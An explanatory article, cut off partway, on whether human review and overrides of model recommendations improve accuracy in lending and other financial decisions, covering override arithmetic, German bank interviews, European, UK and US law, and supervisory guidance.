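# Human intervention in AI-assisted financial decisions and its effect on accuracy

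## Scores, overrides and the meaning of an accurate decision

Human intervention in AI-assisted financial decisions means that people check, adjust, overturn or approve a model's output. Lenders use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, insurers to price policies, banks to flag suspicious payments, and investment firms to forecast returns. Some firms apply the model's output automatically. Others let a loan officer, underwriter or portfolio manager change it, expecting better decisions. Whether decisions improve has to be tested, and the answer depends partly on how accuracy is measured, because a reviewer who stops more bad loans will usually turn away more good customers as well. Most of the direct evidence comes from lending, which also has the simplest structure because the bank lends or refuses and the borrower repays or defaults.

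### From application to outcome

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) used a roundtable of 13 experts and interviews with 19 people to reconstruct how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. One bank adviser described a couple in which the man had taken a severance offer because he was close to retirement. The severance pay would easily support them for the ten months until his pension began, but under the bank's rating system he had no income.

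To assess a credit application, the bank combines its own records, such as income, spending and account history, with an outside credit score, which in Germany usually comes from the agency Schufa. A score is a single number that summarises an applicant's estimated risk. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from 2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examining card lenders, explains how a modeller builds one. The modeller takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, looks for characteristics that separate good from bad, and assigns points to them. Someone has to decide what "bad" means. For borrowers with sound credit histories, lenders commonly count an account as bad when payment is 90 days or more late or when they have written off the debt. The score estimates how likely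 that event is, but is generally a poor guide to how much money the lender will lose if it happens.

The lender turns the score into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off, the score below which it will not lend. The result is a recommendation, which is the model's output for a case (approve or refuse, a price, a credit limit, an alert) before any person has acted on it. At the German banks, the recommendation is a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve, and red means they should reject. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, so the loan officer passes the file to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Sending a case to a person under a fixed rule like this is a referral. Some American card lenders also do this, manually reviewing every applicant whose score falls within a certain band. The German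 systems follow rules set by management and do not use machine learning, although some of the staff who worked with them daily called them AI.

The adviser expected any such system to turn the couple down. Under full automation, the recommendation takes effect without a person looking at the individual case, and the couple get no loan. In a human-in-the-loop set-up, a person must act on the recommendation, or can change it, before the decision takes effect. "Human-in-the-loop" has other meanings too. Computer scientists often use it for people who help to train a system, and Züger and colleagues use it for anyone with a significant influence on decision quality at any stage of a system's life. The narrower sense above, which is close to the one in Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, suits the question of how review affects individual decisions.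 Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop supervision, where a system runs by itself while people monitor its performance and step in when something looks wrong.

If the adviser's bank lends to the couple anyway, that is an override, a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation by reversing it or changing its terms. Credit managers call it a low-side override when a lender accepts an applicant whom the system refuses. The opposite is a high-side override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference wiki, gives the example of rejecting a new customer whom the system would accept. The outcome is known only after the decision. If the couple keep up their payments, the override was right, but if the bank had refused them, nobody would have learned whether they would have repaid the loan.

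### Accurate predictions and accurate decisions

A score can be accurate in two senses. It ranks well if people with worse scores default more often than people with better ones. It is well calibrated if the default rates the lender expects for each score match the actual rates. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The ranking may still be perfect, since the predictions for every other score could be too low as well, but the bank has underestimated the risk at this score by a factor of five.

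A lender makes a wrongful approval when it lends to someone who defaults, and a wrongful refusal when it turns down someone who would have repaid. Decision accuracy is the share of cases in which it makes neither mistake, and it depends on the approval cut-off as much as on the score. If 95% of applicants would repay, a bank that approves everybody has a decision accuracy of 95%, even though it does nothing to distinguish applicants who would repay from those who would default.

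Lenders do not judge their decisions by accuracy alone. According to Züger and colleagues, a credit institution considers a decision good if it is at least profitable, has low default rates and complies with the law. Profit has to be calculated separately, after the simpler step of counting mistakes.

### What overrides do to accuracy

When the decision is a plain yes or no, an override corrects a mistake if the model was wrong and creates one if it was right. Confirming a recommendation leaves accuracy unchanged. Schoeffer and colleagues express this in two identities. The model's accuracy equals the share of cases in which the person follows correct advice plus the share in which the person overrides correct advice. Final accuracy equals the share in which the person follows correct advice plus the share in which the person overrides wrong advice. The change in accuracy is therefore the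 share of correct overrides minus the share of wrong ones.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *o* the share of cases that the reviewer overrides, and *q* the override precision, meaning the share of overrides in which the person was right and the model wrong. Correct overrides then make up *oq* of all cases and wrong ones *o*(1 − *q*), so that

new accuracy = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan applications, a model is right on 900, and a loan officer overrides 80 of its decisions. If 50 of the overrides are correct and 30 are wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If those numbers are reversed, it falls to 88%. Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are correct, however accurate the model is.

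Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, which is a demanding standard when the model is already right 90% of the time. An officer who overrode 80 of 1,000 files at random would correct 8 mistakes and introduce 72, lowering accuracy to 83.6%. To break even, the officer has to find the model's mistakes at five times the rate of chance. With a model that is right 70% of the time, random overrides would succeed in 30% of cases, which is much closer to the half needed to break even. The reviewer's task therefore gets harder as the model improves.

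Overrides can also become too numerous to improve accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so an officer who overrides 200 files can at best correct all 100 and spoil 100 others, leaving accuracy unchanged. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a gain is possible only if the person follows more than 2*a* − 1 of the recommendations, where *a* is the model's accuracy. In this case, that means more than 80%. Even when the person overrides few enough recommendations for a gain to be possible, the override rate alone is a poor guide to final accuracy. In one of their examples, a model is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person overrides 3. Final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which 3 are overridden.

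Supervisors nevertheless watch the override rate, with some reason. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, and the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign of a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies. Average override precision can also mislead. Suppose the officer who was right in 50 of 80 overrides makes 20 more, on weaker grounds, and is right in 5 of them. Override precision over all 100 is still 55%, but accuracy has fallen from 92% to 91%.

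The formula works poorly for two kinds of cases. A changed price or credit limit is seldom simply right or wrong, so it has to be valued in money. A yellow light comes with no recommendation that the analyst could reverse, so the analyst's decision counts as an override only once someone has specified what the system would have done alone, for instance by applying a single cut-off to everyone.

Complementarity, in which person and model together do better than either would alone, is a stricter standard than beating the model. (Schoeffer and colleagues use the word for any improvement on the model.) When the model is more accurate than the person, the two standards are equivalent, because a pair that beats the model also beats the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that in this situation complementarity occurs exactly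 when more than half of the overrides are right, provided that the final decision follows the person and model whenever they agree. When the person is more accurate than the model, a pair can beat the model and still do worse than the person would alone.

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system and then decided. The tasks are very different from credit decisions, but the counts illustrate the formula. In a study of knee scans, the simulated system was right in 80.2% of 1,548 readings. The radiologists departed from it 452 times and were right in 203 of those cases, or 45%, so accuracy fell to 77.3%. In a study of bowel lesions, the system was right 72.9% of the time and the doctors were right in 74% of their 1,623 departures from it. Accuracy rose to 80.2%, above the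 76.9% the doctors had reached alone. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven data sets, each time where the doctors alone were already somewhat more accurate than the system. In the other four, the system was more accurate than the doctors and most of the overrides were wrong. Seven data sets are too few to establish a general rule, and the design was not a controlled test, but the pattern is what one would expect if good models make few mistakes and those are hard to spot.

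### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting mistakes gives a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal the same weight, which few lenders would do. Suppose a lender loses 5,000 on a default and earns 500 on a good loan. If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, lending earns 500*p* − 5,000(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 5,000/5,500, or about 91%. An officer should therefore be more than 91% sure of repayment before approving someone the model refused, but a chance of default above about 9% is enough to justify refusing someone the model approved.

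The same figures show why calibration matters. In the FDIC's example, if a group of 20 customers has one bad account, the good accounts earn the lender 9,500 and the bad one loses it 5,000. With five bad accounts, the lender earns 7,500 and loses 25,000. The lender should accept the group in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the ranking of customers is the same.

They also show why a sensible lender refuses many applicants who would have repaid. Take 100 applicants whose true chance of default is 15%. Refusing them all is wrong for the 85 who would have repaid, so decision accuracy is 15%. Approving them all would raise accuracy to 85% but lose 32,500. A bank chooses its cut-off by this sort of comparison, weighing the revenue from a higher approval rate against the cost of the extra bad loans, and often including marketing and customer service expenses.

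Now return to the officer with 80 overrides in 1,000 cases, and separate the two directions in which the overrides could go.

| The 80 overrides | Right | Wrong | Accuracy (was 90%) | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing applicants whom the model approved | 50 | 30 | 92% | +235,000 |
| Refusing applicants whom the model approved | 30 | 50 | 88% | +125,000 |
| Approving applicants whom the model refused | 50 | 30 | 92% | −125,000 |
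| Approving applicants whom the model refused | 30 | 50 | 88% | −235,000 |

The officer in the second row is wrong more often than right and lowers accuracy by two points, but the bank is 125,000 better off. The 30 defaults avoided would have cost 150,000, while the 50 lost customers would have brought in 25,000. In the third row, the officer raises accuracy but costs the bank 125,000. A single override precision for all overrides would hide this, so any evaluation in money has to measure approvals and refusals separately.

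The thresholds depend on the amounts at stake. If collateral cut the loss on a default to 1,000, the officer would need only a 67% chance of repayment to justify approving a refused applicant. Since scores are weak at predicting the size of losses, someone who knows what the bank could recover may improve profit without being any better than the model at predicting default. The bank also pays for the review of every file the officer opens. If the officer reviews 400 files at 25 each and overrides 80 of them, the bank must subtract 10,000 from whatever the overrides earned.

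### Where a reviewer's advantage can come from

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) names two reasons a person might be right when the model is wrong: the person has information that the model lacks, or the two have different capabilities and so process the same information differently. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sensibly advises identifying the specific source in each case before assuming that a combination will do better. Expectations should be modest by default. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* notes that researchers have rarely observed the effect, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that human-AI teams on average do worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

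The adviser to the couple with the severance pay knew about the payment and the date of the pension, but the rating system had no place for either. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema. However well the formula works, anyone who learns that a man has just broken his leg should disregard its prediction for him. Lending researchers distinguish hard information, which is easy to record as data, from soft information, which consists of impressions or context that are difficult to codify, such as how a borrower explains a lawsuit. The severance payment is fairly hard information, since it can be recorded as an amount and a date. Another banking expert whom Züger and colleagues interviewed complained that online application forms have no free text field, so some customers can't fully describe their situations.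 A better form would remove part of the advantage that people have in such cases, but the advantage they get from soft information would last longer.

Another of the advisers' stories shows how a person and a model can process the same information differently. A customer's figures look fine, but a colleague in the credit department objects that the bank does not lend in that sector because it once had a default there. A model can also take the sector into account, but the colleague gives it far more weight because of one remembered loss. The adviser reasonably thought that a machine's lack of this subjective element could be an advantage or a disadvantage. A person may recognise a pattern too rare for the model to have learned, but may also see one where there is none.

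In the theoretical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and a machine can do better together than either alone only if, as the machine improves, it becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their information overlaps, the narrower that interval. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) finds that if the person's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, so that they tend to err in opposite directions, the decision-maker has strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each one's information is. A credit officer who relies on the same file and the same warning signs as the model meets neither condition well. According to the simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), when person and model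 share few inputs, routing each case to one or the other may be more prudent than combining their judgements on every case, which is an argument for referral over general review.

An officer with a real advantage can still waste it by trusting the model too little or too much. Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than its record justifies. An averse officer overrides often, and most of the recommendations he or she overturns were right. Automation bias means accepting a model's output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. In one condition of an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions outside finance about which the model had low confidence. Of these participants, 77% adopted the model's suggestion when it was right and 61% did so when it was wrong.

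## Where people still decide, and where the law requires them to

A loan officer who has information the model lacks can use it only if the bank lets them act on it. Several people handle each application, with different information and powers. Züger and colleagues expected to find one person reviewing one machine recommendation, but they soon dropped that assumption because people were influencing the decision at many stages, some long before the customer applied.

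### People along the path of a German loan

Managers act first by setting the rules and cut-offs, without looking at individual applicants. They consider the European Central Bank's interest rates, discrimination law and how many skilled staff the bank can find. IT staff then build the managers' choices into the system. Moving a cut-off can change thousands of decisions at once, but none of these changes counts as an override because the recommendation changes too. Internal and external auditors, the German supervisor BaFin and the European Central Bank check the products and processes afterwards.

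The front-desk adviser mostly verifies information. The adviser sees the customer, the documents and the entry form, and can correct a figure before the system calculates anything. Banking staff often named input errors as a reason applications fail. If a customer enters a monthly income in a field for annual income, correcting it may turn a red light green without anyone overriding the system. A bank that judged its advisers only by their overrides would miss these corrections. Online applicants have to check their own entries, and Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave the applicant as the only person in the loop.

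Advisers have less discretion once the light appears. According to HIIG's *Der Human in the Loop bei der automatisierten Kreditvergabe*, the institute's German-language summary of the project, front-desk staff can see the credit score and other relevant data but have no discretion when the light is green or red. According to the research paper, however, staff should "generally" follow the light but may depart from it in special circumstances. Practice probably varies between banks. A financial researcher told the team that a bank representative had said at a conference that the bank would refuse a consumer loan, even if everything looked good, when an employee had a bad gut feeling about it. The researcher added that this happened more often with property loans. Such a refusal would be a high-side override, although the team heard the story second-hand.

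A yellow rating sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the customer's financial data and makes the final decision. The bank calls this the "four-eyes" principle because a second person looks at the case. Analysts can also overrule a clear rating. A credit risk manager explained that an analyst may have reasons to approve a loan despite a poor rating, or may find other points against a customer with a good one.

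Staff handle some cases entirely by hand. One adviser had customers on parental leave who wanted a home loan, and he didn't expect the bank to grant it. A colleague found their situation understandable and told him to do everything manually. In such cases, staff can consider the family's whole situation, including income that will resume after the leave, and design a solution that the form has no fields for. The system may never produce a recommendation, so the bank has nothing to compare the decision with unless it also runs the case through the model.

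Züger and colleagues regard this handling of special cases as a distinct human role, and argue that a fully automated system would most likely have decided such cases badly. That is plausible for the couple with the severance payment, but the researchers can't tell from their study how often it is true. They did not collect repayment records, and 10 of their 19 interviewees worked for lenders. Staff are more likely to remember an exception that worked than one that ended in default, and lenders' employees have some interest in believing that their judgement matters. The researchers also say that comparing the arrangement with full automation was beyond the scope of their study. Their interviews are good evidence of who can change a decision, but weak evidence of whether the change makes it more accurate.

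### Prices, alerts and appeals

A person may also change the terms without changing the approval decision. Typically, an officer with pricing authority sees the recommended interest rate or credit limit alongside the customer's request and can adjust it within a set range. A senior colleague must approve anything outside that range. The customer then accepts, negotiates or borrows elsewhere. Loans to companies have more terms to adjust. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lenders' lawyers, lists pricing, collateral requirements, monitoring frequency and covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet during the loan, such as a ceiling on debt.

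When a monitoring system flags something unusual, it sends an alert to an analyst. For a suspicious payment, the analyst usually sees the transaction beside the customer's history and can release it, hold it while they make enquiries, or escalate it to an investigator. The bank may then block the account or report the matter to the authorities. For a corporate loan, the alert might be that the borrower is running short of cash, and a manager decides whether to contact the borrower, change the risk rating or do nothing. According to the Legal 500 article, the alert also leaves a dated record that may later help prove when the bank knew of the problem. If the system sends more alerts than staff can review, managers may start to ignore serious ones, and the bank will have a record of warnings that nobody acted on.

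Appeals are the last stage of human review. The reviewer has the original file, the refusal and anything the applicant has added, such as a corrected document or an explanation, and can confirm the refusal, approve the application or offer different terms. Appeals can reduce wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because people who receive loans they will fail to repay have no reason to complain. Appeals also help only the applicants who know they can appeal and take the trouble to do it.

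### How much is fully automated

Official figures suggest that UK financial firms rarely let AI decide alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. Of these automated cases, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only 2% of all use cases had fully autonomous decision-making.

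The 2% is a share of use cases, not of the loans, claims or payments that firms decide without a person. A use case is one application of AI within a firm, so a tool for searching internal documents counts as much as a system that screens every card payment. A single autonomous fraud filter could decide on millions of payments a year. Operations and IT made up about 22% of the use cases, twice the share of retail banking, and firms rated 62% of all use cases as low materiality, meaning they had little effect on the business and its customers.

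The two regulators published a new survey on 26 October 2026, with 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered the full questionnaire. The detailed questions covered AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps instead of producing a single output. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results for the 105 firms:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
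|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy and little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The categories overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agents. Including plans for the coming year, at most 9% of the firms would let agents do more sensitive work, such as placing trades, starting a payment or approving an outcome for a customer.

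The 2% figures from the two surveys measure different things, so they don't show that full automation has stayed level since 2024. The earlier figure is a share of use cases, while the later one is a share of firms, about two of 105. The later figure also covers only autonomous agents, so a lender that approves card applications automatically with a conventional scoring model could truthfully report having none. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

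Firms often place human approval earlier, when they decide whether to start using a system. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms widely reported human approval and review before deployment, but far fewer reported continued monitoring. DIGIT puts the share with ongoing monitoring at around half. Approving a system is very different from reviewing its decisions, because the approver sees test results rather than individual cases, such as an applicant with an unusual pension date.

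The people supervising these systems may also know little about them. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. Bought systems made up 53% of those with high materiality. In the German study, even some experts directly involved in lending overestimated the technical abilities of their rule-based systems. Someone who mistakes a list of fixed rules for a system that has learned from millions of past loans may well hesitate to overrule it.

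### Files drafted by AI

In the older workflow, a person clearly exercises judgement when they receive the score and decide whether to follow it. Language models make that point harder to identify because they help write the file the person relies on. The main document in corporate lending is the credit memorandum, which describes the borrower and argues for or against the loan. A committee of senior bankers usually bases its decision on this memorandum. AI tools now review the borrower's accounts, summarise documents, flag possible covenant breaches and draft parts of the memorandum.

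The Legal 500 article on underwriting describes how such a tool can gain unintended influence. A bank buys it for financial spreading, which means putting a borrower's accounts into a standard format. The tool then starts flagging borrowers who are close to breaching a covenant, and later drafting passages of the memorandum. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings start to move with its output, but nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for its new purpose. This is a lawyer's scenario, not a documented case, and the article does not estimate how common it is.

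The article identifies a real difficulty in measuring human intervention. A committee that rejects a score of 640 has clearly overridden it, but one that approves a loan after reading an AI-written summary may never learn that the summary left out a lawsuit. The bank's records will then show a human decision with no override. The article recommends that banks ask whether a person can override the tool and whether they track overrides. For those answers to be useful, banks would also need to keep the AI's original draft so that an investigator could see what the banker changed.

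A person who reads the draft instead of the accounts also loses some independence from the machine, which leaves less scope for the two to complement each other. Faster drafting could still improve decisions if bankers used the time saved to visit the borrower or question the forecasts. Whether they do depends on the bank, and the available descriptions of practice are not enough to tell.

Banks are more cautious about using AI to set their loan-loss allowances, the money they set aside for loans that customers may fail to repay, and people still decide the amount. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) cites accounting advisers who said that banks use AI to refresh a borrower's credit score, update the value of collateral, check whether a property is up for sale and match the terms in loan documents. Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly said the difficulty was explaining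 the allowance to auditors and regulators, who need to know which factors the system considered and why two loans received different estimates. He expected that banks would have to run AI estimates alongside their existing methods for a long time before regulators fully trusted the AI estimates.

Lugo quotes three advisers from two firms, so her article reports the views of well-placed observers and is not a survey. Their reason for keeping people in charge does not show that people are more accurate, because a human estimate may be easier to defend to an auditor without being closer to the losses that later occur. The trial Nachand describes would provide evidence on accuracy, because the bank could eventually compare both estimates with the actual losses.

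AI agents make case-by-case review harder to sustain. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's 2026 study of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. At meetings hosted by the Bank of England in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems could do (*Summary of AI roundtables*, Bank of England, 2026). Members of the AI Consortium, a group convened by the Bank, discussed one such limit, a predefined "circuit breaker" for some high-risk uses (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Measures like these move people from deciding individual cases towards human-on-the-loop supervision.

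Cost also gives firms a reason to ask which human checks they need. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about one bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and computing charges made up 20% to 25%. These figures come from a single agent and may not hold for others, and MongoDB sells technology to companies that are building such systems.

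### European law

The law limits how far a firm can remove people from decisions, and accuracy is only one of the reasons. Rebecca Crootof and two other legal scholars, whose work Züger and colleagues build on, list nine roles for a person in an automated process, including correcting errors. A person may also be there to justify the decision, respect the dignity of those it affects, slow the process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong. A law can serve these aims by requiring a person to be present, to be competent or to have the power to change the result. A reviewer could meet all three requirements and still make decisions worse, if most of their overrides were mistaken. To rule that out, the law would also have to require evidence that the review improves decisions.

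Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore requires these lenders to have a person review a loan decision only if the applicant asks.

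Züger and colleagues observe that the article has led firms to include people *pro forma* to escape the rules on automated decisions. To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities state in their guidelines that oversight must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who approves every red light without opening the file would not meet that requirement.

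In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The case involved a woman who asked Schufa, the German credit agency, how it had calculated her score after a lender refused her. Schufa argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Züger and colleagues read the judgment to mean that a person who merely accepts a recommendation does not turn an automated decision into a human one. Their reading extends the ruling somewhat, because the case concerned a credit agency and not a reviewer inside a bank, but the reasoning carries over well. The ruling also creates an awkward incentive, because the better a score is, the more sensible it is for a lender to draw strongly on it, and the more likely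 Article 22 is to apply.

In a later case, C-203/22, the Court held that a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. This makes an appeal more useful, as the couple with the severance payment could argue their case far better if they knew the bank had recorded their income as zero.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. Where a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, it gives the consumer the right to obtain human intervention on request. This consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that a decision was not *solely* automated because a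 loan officer took part. That argument matters much less under the Directive, because the right exists even if an officer was involved from the start. The Directive also covers simple rule-based systems such as the German traffic light.

The Directive generally applies to consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, so the parents who wanted a home loan could not rely on it. It gives applicants the right to a review, but does not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs or how often reviews should overturn refusals. A creditor could uphold every contested refusal and still comply, provided that the reviews were genuine.

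The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

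The AI Act describes what makes a reviewer capable in more detail than the other European rules. It may not cover the systems in the Humboldt study, because its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. A statistical credit score that feeds into the traffic light might still be covered. The Act also does not require an officer to examine each file. A lender could approve loans automatically while trained staff monitored the results and could intervene, as long as it also complied with the GDPR and the Credit Directive.

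### British and American law

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, but keeps the strictest limits for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules probably still apply to a lender whose employee clicks "confirm" on every recommendation.

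The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. In October 2026, it published examples of good and poor practice. According to Legal 500's survey of AI in financial services, the regulator expects controls in proportion to risk, human oversight, and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. Later in October, four UK regulators confirmed in a joint statement that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm using it. If an agent wrongly refuses a loan, the lender is as responsible as it would be if an employee had refused it.

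US federal law does not require a person to be involved in refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require creditors to notify applicants of an adverse action, such as a refusal. When a creditor must state its reasons, it has to give the specific principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The same standard applies whether a model or a person makes the decision, and the rules also cover business credit, with somewhat different notice procedures. A lender can automate its refusals completely if it can identify the real reasons. Someone who refuses a customer because of a bad gut feeling, as in the German anecdote, would find it harder to comply.

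Some states go further. Colorado's SB 26-189, effective from 1 January 2027, covers automated technology used in consequential decisions about individuals, including lending. The Legal 500 article on underwriting describes the law's rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review, subject to statutory limits. A company applying for a loan does not have these rights, but they may matter when the bank also assesses an owner who guarantees the loan.

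The main binding rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must the person be competent? | Must the person be able to change the result? | Must review improve decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In the decision, or on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, according to regulators' guidelines | Yes, according to the same guidelines | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | On request, if the assessment involves automated processing | Not specified | The creditor must review the decision | No |
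| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | As overseer of the system, not necessarily in each case | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK data protection law | On request, after a significant automated decision | Not specified | The applicant must be able to contest the decision | No |
| US Regulation B | No | No | No | No |

As the last column shows, a lender can meet every one of these duties without ever calculating its override precision, so compliance is poor evidence that its reviewers make lending more accurate. The rights still matter, because an applicant may deserve an explanation and a hearing even if the average review changes nothing.

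### Guidance from supervisors

Supervisors' guidance addresses performance more directly, though it has less legal force. In the United States, SR 11-7, issued in 2011 and formerly the main text, told banks to examine why staff overrode their models and to analyse how the overrides performed. It treated overrides that consistently improved results as a sign that the model needed revision. This makes sensible use of reviewers' knowledge. If officers keep correctly overriding the model to approve applicants with severance payments, the bank should add a field for those payments so that officers can turn to cases that are still hard to record.

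On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Fed expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Under the new guidance, how closely a model is scrutinized depends on its risk. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

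SR 26-2 therefore covers a conventional machine-learning score but not a language model that drafts the memorandum about the same borrower. General supervisory expectations about sound lending, privacy and outside suppliers still apply to the bank's use of that language model. The agencies also plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). None of this legally requires a bank to have a person approve a loan, to give that person particular powers or to prove that the review works, because guidance describes what examiners expect to see and does not carry the force of law.

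The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has broader guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, gives 7 October 2026 as the date of adoption. According to the tracker, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems start a year later, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle start on 7 October 2028. The version that MAS proposed in November 2025 included human oversight among the life-cycle controls, along with testing, fairness and cybersecurity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

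MAS wants institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risks, so the guidelines do not require a person in every decision. Pan, in his Business Times article, proposes that banks should also have to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls, and that the industry should gather evidence on where intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a bank may need some checkpoints for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. He thinks human judgement may be justified for a rejected loan, a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but may not be needed when an agent assembles documents within tight permissions.

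## Loan officers compared with automated underwriting

A lender deciding whether a human checkpoint is worth its cost needs to know how well its staff and its model each perform alone, because good overrides are harder to find when the model is much better than the staff. In three studies of lending, the model outperformed people. Only one was an experiment, and the result depended partly on how good the model was.

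### A random split at an American car lender

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys its loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 the lender introduced a system that could replace its underwriters, the employees who approve applications and set the terms. It ran the two side by side and assigned each application to one or the other at random, with equal probability, so neither had better applicants on average. About 2 million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

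*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Shams and Nguyen, compared underwriters using a pricing grid with a fairly simple algorithm. According to the online appendix to the journal version, the underwriters followed a guideline for sorting applicants into risk tiers, based on facts such as credit score and income, and then charged the rate for that tier. The algorithm put the risk factors into an equation estimated by regression.

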